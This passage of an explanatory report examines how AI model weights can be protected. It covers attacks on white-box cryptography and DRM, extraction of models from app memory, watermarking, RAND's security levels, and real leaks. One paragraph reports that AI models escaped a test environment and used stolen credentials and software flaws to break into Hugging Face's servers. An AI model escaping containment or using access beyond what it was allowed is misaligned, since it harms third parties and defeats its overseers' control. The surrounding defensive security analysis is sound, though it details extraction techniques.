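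Billet and colleagues had to understand the design in detail, but later attackers mostly did not. In 2016, researchers presented Differential Computation Analysis, which adapts a method for attacking smart cards. The attacker runs the program on many inputs and records the values it reads and writes in memory. For each possible value of one key byte, the attacker predicts one bit of an intermediate result for each input and checks whether the predictions match a pattern in the recordings. The right guess usually stands out because the scrambling doesn't remove every trace of the original values. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker tests 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸ keys.

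Quarkslab's *Differential fault analysis on white box AES implementations* describes another method borrowed from hardware attacks. The attacker changes a value partway through a calculation and compares the faulty result with the correct one. The way the error spreads depends on the key. Such smart card attacks are useful against white-box programs because they work without the attacker having to understand the program. Chow and colleagues had thought they would be obsolete there, since an attacker who can see everything has no need for them.

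### The WhibOx contests

In the WhibOx contests, designers post white-box programs and attackers try to extract the keys. The designers don't have to explain how their programs work. WhibOx lists four editions, the latest in 2024.

| Edition | What the programs did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | Attackers broke every valid entry |
| 2019 | AES encryption | The winning entry apparently survived to the end |
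| 2021 | ECDSA, a common type of digital signature | No entry survived more than two days |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | Attackers apparently broke the two best entries |

The organizers started the WhibOx contest because companies were building their own secret white-box designs for DRM and mobile payments instead of relying on published ones. In 2017, designers submitted 94 programs, one of which was invalid. Only 13 stayed unbroken long enough to score any points, according to *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019). The longest any program survived was 28 days (WhibOx, 2019).

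The designers did better in 2019. An attacker who breaks a program earns its current score, which rises the longer the program survives. The winning entry, by Biryukov and Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, reached 3,308 points, while no attacker had more than 728. Apparently nobody had extracted its key when the contest closed, 51 days after it went online.

Signatures proved harder to protect. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022) report in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* that every entry in the 2021 contest was broken within two days, and they call the problem open. On the WhibOx (2024) scoreboard, the winning design, from the security company IDEMIA, has 224.03 points, the same as the top attackers, a team mostly from Germany's federal office for information security. IDEMIA's attack score also equals the German team's design score. If the 2019 scoring rule still applied, the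 matching scores mean that the two teams broke each other's programs.

White-box cryptography can still be useful despite these results. Chow and colleagues recommend replacing the software regularly, so that each version has to resist attack only until the next one replaces it. A design that lasts 51 days could be good enough for a key that changes every month.

### How attackers broke Widevine

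In January 2019, the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken Widevine L3 in Chrome on Linux. He used fault analysis to recover the key from its white-box AES. Android Police's *Google's Widevine L3 DRM used by Netflix, Hulu and HBO has been broken* (2019) quotes him as saying it took "a few evenings of work". According to Threatpost's *Researchers Compromise Netflix Content in Widevine DRM Hack*, he said Google had acknowledged the problem but could do little about it. The security company Fidus later used its own break to get content from Netflix, and withheld the details.

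At the end of 2020, Tomer Hadad published a Chrome extension for Windows that contained a device key from L3. Patat and colleagues report that this version of L3 used a white-box form of RSA, a different cipher, and that Hadad recovered the key through mathematical analysis. Google patched the flaw and had the extension and its copies removed from GitHub.

Patat and colleagues found the L3 root key on a Nexus 5 phone without attacking the obfuscation. The protected code copied the keybox into memory, used it and released the memory without wiping it. They searched the released memory for a block with the right size and format, and found exactly one. Google patched this flaw too. But Neodyme, a security company, writes that people have broken L3 many times in recent years, mostly by reading the device key from a running copy of Widevine.

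Microsoft's PlayReady, a competing system, may have a similar weakness. In Packet Storm's *Microsoft PlayReady Cryptography Weakness*, a researcher claims to have rebuilt a video's key from PlayReady's white-box data.

L1 has held up better, but attackers have broken it as well. According to Patat and colleagues, Zhao explained at Black Hat Asia in 2021 how he had recovered the L1 keybox of a Pixel 4 phone. He did not show how to decrypt a film with it. Every kind of trusted execution environment needs its own version of the L1 code, and any of these versions could contain a flaw. Patat and colleagues also found that the L1 code on the phones they studied was not obfuscated and contained readable debugging messages, which helped them understand L3.

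An attacker can choose which device to attack. All L3 devices receive the same key for a given film, so someone who wants the film can use an old phone with a known flaw, as long as the service still supports it. A developer who ships one model to every customer has the same problem. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key doesn't help, because the decrypted weights are identical and a thief needs only the least protected copy.

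### A hidden key and readable weights

Suppose a developer had a perfect white-box program that never revealed its key. It could encrypt a model, send it to a customer and let the program decrypt it there:

1. The encrypted file would be useless to anyone who copied it from the disk.
2. To run the model, the program would decrypt the weights and write them to memory.
3. The GPU or CPU would read the weights from there, and so could the customer.

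Chow and colleagues recognized this objection and answered it for films and music. They considered the damage small if an attacker could keep using one compromised machine but nobody could publish a key that unlocks the content everywhere. For weights, the damage is complete once one machine reveals the plaintext.

*MPEG-CENC* (Buchanan, 2024) lists the same leak among the usual ways of copying streamed video. A player decrypts the video in one component and decompresses it in another, and the data can leak as it moves between them. The thief gets an exact copy of the original file without learning the key.

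White-box decryption would also be slow for a large model. In the 2002 design, each 16-byte block takes about 3,000 table lookups. At a billion lookups per second, one processor core would need about 52 hours to decrypt the 1 TB example, and 64 cores about 50 minutes. Developers would more likely use the white-box program only to decrypt a second, ordinary key, as Chow and colleagues suggest for other uses. Standard AES, which is fast, would then use that key to decrypt the weights, but the key would be in memory as well.

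The developer could try to keep the weights scrambled in memory too and build the scrambling into the model's arithmetic, as the white-box design does with its key. Replacing each weight with a table of two-byte results for 256 possible inputs would increase the example model's size from 1 TB to 512 TB. That is impractical even without counting the tables needed to add the results.

Scrambling that took less computation wouldn't solve the problem either, because a thief could copy a scrambled model that still gives correct answers and run it as it is. Chow and colleagues recognized a version of this risk, that an attacker could take the whole white-box program and use it in place of the key. They therefore made the program accept and return only scrambled data, which the surrounding software has to unscramble. A model has to accept and return ordinary text, so the thief would copy the surrounding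 software too. The thief might find a scrambled model harder to study or retrain, but could still run it or sell access to it.

### Models extracted from phone apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41 percent) stored their models without encryption, so anyone could copy the models from the app's files.

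For apps with encrypted models, Sun and colleagues built a deliberately simple tool that watches an app's memory and copies the model once the app has decrypted it. They examined 82 models but often couldn't get the app to run its model, for example because a Chinese loan app required a local bank account. The tool extracted 18 of the 29 models that ran, which is 62 percent, though they report 66.

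Developers often buy the same model from one supplier, so the 18 models affected 347 apps. Of 15 extracted models listed in detail, the tool caught 12 as the app was about to release the memory that held them. The apps had not wiped that memory, the same mistake Patat and colleagues found in Widevine.

Extra layers of encryption did not help. One loan app encrypted each model separately, packed the models into an archive and then encrypted the archive. The tool still found the plaintext, because the app had to remove every layer before it could use the model. Another app encrypted both the model and the code that ran it, but lost both protections once the code was running.

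The study is old, and the largest model it lists was 20 MB. A model of several gigabytes would take longer to copy, but the attack would work the same way. The weakness is that the weights sit in ordinary memory as plaintext, and a larger model is easier to find there.

Sun and colleagues considered secure hardware the most promising defense and asked whether phones could run models inside a trusted execution environment, the way Widevine L1 handles video. One difficulty is that 54 percent of the apps used the phone's GPU, which such an environment can't easily use. L1 avoids this problem because protected hardware covers the video's whole path. Tessera, the proposed chip design that decrypts weights inside the accelerator, would give models a similarly protected path, but nobody has built it. Confidential computing already provides such a path on a customer's server, although an owner with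 an interposer can attack it.

Sun and colleagues reported their findings to 12 companies, and five replied. One was waiting for hardware that could protect its models. Another assumed that malicious users might eventually get some of the model's data, but not in a form they could use.

### Where the comparison with video fails

Streaming services can tolerate some piracy because they earn money from a large catalog and many subscribers, and most viewers find it easier to pay than to look for a stolen copy. They also limit the damage by sending only lower-quality video to L3 devices. A model developer can similarly put a small model on customers' devices and keep its most capable one on its own servers. But if the capable model has to run on a customer's machine, the company can lose a large part of its value from a single stolen copy.

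DRM also recovers from a break more easily. Patat and colleagues handed over the keys they had extracted so that the companies could revoke them, and Google could patch the software. This didn't undo the copying of earlier films, but the service could protect the next film with new keys. A model developer can also change its keys, which protects later models but not weights that have already leaked.

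Someone who can't get at the decrypted video can still film the screen. Buchanan calls this impossible to prevent, though the copy is imperfect. The nearest equivalent for a model is to collect its answers and train another model to imitate them. This works even if the weights never leave the developer's servers, so better protection for weights on a customer's machine would not prevent it.

Both industries also use licenses. Sun and colleagues found that some suppliers checked an app's license before decrypting the model. The apps often stored the license file without protection, and in 60 cases different companies used the same license. Twelve companies shared one of these licenses. A supplier can instead require each device to get permission from its server, so that the supplier can count devices and refuse unknown ones. But once a device has permission, its owner can copy the decrypted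 model and run it without the license check.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognize a copy. Buchanan notes that watermarks can discourage people from filming the screen, because the service may be able to trace the recording to an account. A developer could similarly give each customer a slightly different version of a model and compare a leaked copy with its records. Ten bits can distinguish 1,000 customers, although a practical mark would repeat them many times in case the thief damages some.

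Another kind of watermark is in the model's behavior. The developer trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions, then asks a suspicious service the same questions. The developer doesn't need to see the stolen weights. The answers can show that the service uses the developer's model, but they identify the customer who leaked it only if each customer's copy has its own questions.

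A thief can try to remove either kind. Sun and colleagues warn that retraining can make a stolen model look very different from the original. Customers can also compare their copies to find the marks. Suppose the developer marks each copy by moving 10,000 weights slightly up or down in a random pattern. Two customers' copies would differ in about 5,000 of those weights, which the customers could then change at random. The roughly 5,000 marks their copies share would still identify them. If ten customers compared copies, only about 20 marks would be the same in all of them, which would make tracing much harder.

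Tracing a leaked copy to a customer also doesn't prove that the customer leaked it, since an intruder may have stolen it. The risk of being identified may still be a good reason for a customer who signed a contract and has something to lose to guard the model. It matters much less to a foreign intelligence service, which could use the weights privately and never give the developer a copy to examine.

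## Which attackers encryption at rest and in transit still stops

A company that keeps a model on its own servers has to protect the weights from thieves, spies, customers and some of its own staff, but not from the owner of the machines. Encryption at rest and in transit stops only some of these attackers.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, matches types of attacker to the protection needed against them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee or seizing a site with soldiers. They found evidence that attackers had already used most of these methods against real systems.

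The framework has five levels of attacker capability and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at each security level should probably stop attackers of the matching capability and anyone weaker.

| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Main protection it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption with keys of at least 128 bits, on disk and over untrusted networks |
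| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 256-bit keys for storage, held in a key management system; no plaintext weights on public or unencrypted connections |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; no machines shared with other organizations |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; a hardware limit on outgoing data |
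| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Storage and network encryption are therefore part of RAND's two lowest security levels, SL1 and SL2. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 protects weights in use by restricting access instead of encrypting them. In one arrangement, a researcher can run any code on the server that holds the weights but can get only a limited amount of data back. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB per researcher per month and a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to copy the 1 TB example. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months if a copy a tenth of the size were good enough. RAND advises operators to assume roughly that tenfold margin. These quotas also add up to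 600 GB a year, far more than the limit of 1 percent of the weights per year that RAND suggests elsewhere for this arrangement.

Confidential computing enters at SL4. RAND sets three conditions for it:

1. The protected environment must resist physical attacks. In 2024, GPUs in confidential mode did not, and the TEE.fail researchers later extracted an Intel signing key by tapping a server's memory.
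2. The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the environment and stored only there. The loading process for NVIDIA GPUs doesn't meet this condition as written, because a key service outside the machine holds the checkpoint's key.
3. The environment must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. Attestation lets the owner check which code is running, but the owner still has to write and audit it.

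The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND considered it not ready for production in mid-2024. Cloud providers have since put it into production without fully meeting RAND's conditions.

The hardware limit at SL4 is harder to reconcile with a commercial service. RAND gives the example of capping outgoing data at 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. At four bytes per token, that allows about 400 tokens per second, while the serving host in the earlier example produced 10,000. RAND says the right threshold needs more research. Some of its experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

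RAND states that no company could reach SL5 at the time of writing. Its experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels therefore summarize expert opinion and are not a tested standard.

A RAND follow-up extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the research knowledge that goes into a model, and defines five more levels and 44 attack vectors. Another RAND report examines how governments could enforce security standards on AI developers, drawing on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. The proposed SL5 standard sets out detailed requirements for defending against the strongest attackers.

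### Nine attackers

The table shows which of nine attackers the two kinds of encryption stop from copying a model in ordinary use, without confidential computing. With server-side encryption, the storage service decrypts the file, and with client-side encryption, the host does.

| Attacker | Does storage encryption stop them? | Does network encryption stop them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of a disk or backup | Yes, if the key is elsewhere | No | The disk holds only ciphertext |
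| Network eavesdropper | Only client-side encryption | Yes | The connection carries only ciphertext |
| Holder of a leaked storage credential | Only client-side encryption | No | The service decrypts the file for any valid request |
| Storage administrator | Client-side encryption does; server-side encryption depends on who controls the key | No | The service handles plaintext |
| Tenant on the same GPU | No | No | The weights are plaintext in GPU memory |
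| Host administrator | No | No | Root can read files, RAM and keys |
| Hypervisor operator | No | No | The hypervisor can read the virtual machine's RAM |
| Visitor with physical access | Only if they take a drive that is switched off | Only if they tap a network cable | RAM and the PCIe bus carry plaintext |
| Employee with authorized access | No | No | The system decrypts the weights for them |

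Encryption at rest works best against someone who steals a disk, but its protection against someone who steals the whole server depends on where the key is kept. Servers usually have to restart without anyone typing a password, so some get the key from a security chip on the main board. A stolen server may then unlock its own drives. If the server instead requests the key from a service on the company's network, the drives stay locked if the server is stolen. Encryption also makes old drives easier to discard, because destroying the key makes the data unreadable.

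As with memory dumps, drive encryption doesn't carry over to backups, so a backup is protected only if the backup program or its destination encrypts it again. RAND lists less secure additional copies as a separate attack vector and notes that one such copy is enough for a thief, even if the rest of the company's security is excellent.

Network encryption stops an eavesdropper only on the connections that use it. The download from storage is normally encrypted, but traffic between GPUs in different servers often isn't. That traffic can include the weights if one host loads the model from another.

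A storage administrator who can only replace drives and move files sees ciphertext. One who can also change the permissions on the key, or alter the software that decrypts the files, can get the plaintext. A company can give these jobs to different people, and client-side encryption keeps the plaintext away from both.

The visitor can sometimes avoid both kinds of encryption, but this is difficult because cold boot attacks work on RAM rather than HBM, and recording the PCIe bus requires time and special equipment. The earlier cases are stronger evidence that the GPU tenant and the two administrators can avoid the encryption. GPUBreach read another user's weights on a shared workstation card, and the Jetson experiment required only root access.

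An attacker who can run code on the host doesn't need to be employed as an administrator. AI agents can now be such attackers too. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models left a test environment and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The models accessed some internal datasets and credentials there, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

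Authorized employees are the hardest attackers to exclude, because researchers and engineers need to use the weights. RAND suggests that at SL3, 100 people could have access through limited interfaces, 50 could work with the weights on an isolated network and 20 could make copies. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. Both groups assumed that protection would come from limiting access, since encryption doesn't stop someone who is allowed to decrypt the weights.

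By a rough count, storage and network encryption directly address only three of RAND's 38 attack vectors: wiretaps, physical access to a company's systems, and physical access to devices elsewhere, such as a laptop in a hotel room. Even then, they don't protect a running machine.

### Why a storage credential is enough

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that a request is allowed. With server-side encryption, reading a checkpoint usually takes four steps:

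1. A program sends a request for the file, along with its credential.
2. The storage service checks that the credential allows the program to read the file.
3. The service asks a key service to unlock the file's encryption key, then decrypts the file.
4. It sends the plaintext over an encrypted connection.

The program reads the weights without handling the storage key, so a thief who copies its credential can too. Network encryption protects the download from eavesdroppers but doesn't stop the thief.

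Operators can require separate permission to use the encryption key, so that a stolen credential for the storage service alone can't decrypt the weights. This helps if the credential comes from someone who only manages files. But the program that loads the model needs both permissions, so a credential stolen from that program usually has both. Client-side encryption is stronger because the thief also has to steal the key.

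Many operators also use credentials that expire after about an hour, which limits what a thief can do with an old credential found in a log. Unless the storage service refuses outside requests, short expiry is less effective against someone who uses a fresh credential immediately, because a fast connection can transfer 1 TB in minutes.

Attackers have recently targeted stored credentials on a large scale. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Wiz, at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications disclosed security incidents between October and early November 2026. In several of them, the attackers searched the settings where the platforms keep customers' passwords and access keys. Wiz found no single flaw behind the incidents and too little evidence to attribute them all to one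 group.

Wiz traced keys stolen from two companies. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. In one case, heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours. The thieves apparently wanted to run models at other people's expense or resell the access. Their use cost the two companies more than $100,000 together at list prices. The keys gave access to models through a paid service, not to the weights. But a platform that stores such keys may also store credentials for its customers' checkpoints, which would be exposed in the same way.

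### Testing the table on real leaks

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. RAND cites press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly online. The leaker had either received the files legitimately or got them from someone who had, so this case fits the table's last row, except that the authorized person worked outside the company. Encrypting every disk and connection would not have prevented the leak.

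The Mistral model appeared online in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of an early-access customer, again someone with legitimate access to a copy. The leaked version was compressed, yet the press described its performance as close to that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. This supports RAND's advice to assume that a smaller copy may be worth stealing.

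Microsoft's case fits the credential row. In 2023, Wiz discovered that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link to share some models. The link contained a token for the whole storage account, so it exposed 38 TB of data, including backups of two employees' computers. Microsoft's cloud storage automatically encrypts files on disk, but it decrypted them for anyone with the link. No secret model is known to have been stolen, but anyone who found the link could have read a checkpoint stored in the same account.

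An incident in October 2026 came closer to a theft of private weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions by criminals at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. The company discovered the first on October 6, when the attackers took billing information and credentials. On October 24, attackers got in through another company's cloud, which hosted Fireworks' development machines, and ran their own program on those machines.

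*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks' updated notice of November 9 lists a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data the attackers accessed. Reports differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, connects them with the first, while 杨 describes the second as the cause of the wider leak of customer data. Storage encryption would probably not have helped in either case, because the attackers used the company's internal credentials in the first intrusion and ran code in the second on machines that may have had permission to read the files.

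Two of these four cases involved people with authorized copies, and the other two involved credentials or control of a machine. None involved a stolen disk or a tapped cable. Four cases are too few to tell whether encryption has made those methods unattractive or whether people with access and carelessly handled credentials offer an easier route.

### The Khanna letters and the lack of known thefts

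On September 30, 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for information about their defenses. Alper reports for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights.

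The small number of known leaks is reasonable evidence that model weights are rarely stolen and then published. LLaMA and Miqu became known because someone posted them, and a leaked copy of a leading model would probably attract attention just as quickly.

The number is much weaker evidence about spies, who would use the weights privately. RAND says the most advanced hacking groups usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting only detected attacks would therefore underestimate how often such attacks happen.

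Suppose a theft by a state has a 10 percent chance of becoming public within a few years. If ten such thefts had taken place, the chance that none had become public would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The 10 percent is an assumption, but with any low figure, the absence of known thefts would be compatible with several real ones.

A company may not know either. Microsoft could not establish how it lost its signing key because it no longer had the necessary logs. Fireworks first reported that it had found no evidence of access to models, then added unfinished weights to the list a month later. The answers to Khanna's letters would have the same limitation, since he asked for known attempts, but they could still be useful if they included failed ones. Frequent failures would show that capable attackers are trying, whereas the number of known successes depends heavily on how well each company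 looks for them.

The lack of known thefts also doesn't show that encryption is working, because attackers may have had easier ways to get what they wanted. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, training their models on the answers of leading Western ones. Training on a model's answers requires only access to the service, and the criminals who stole keys in October also wanted that kind of access.
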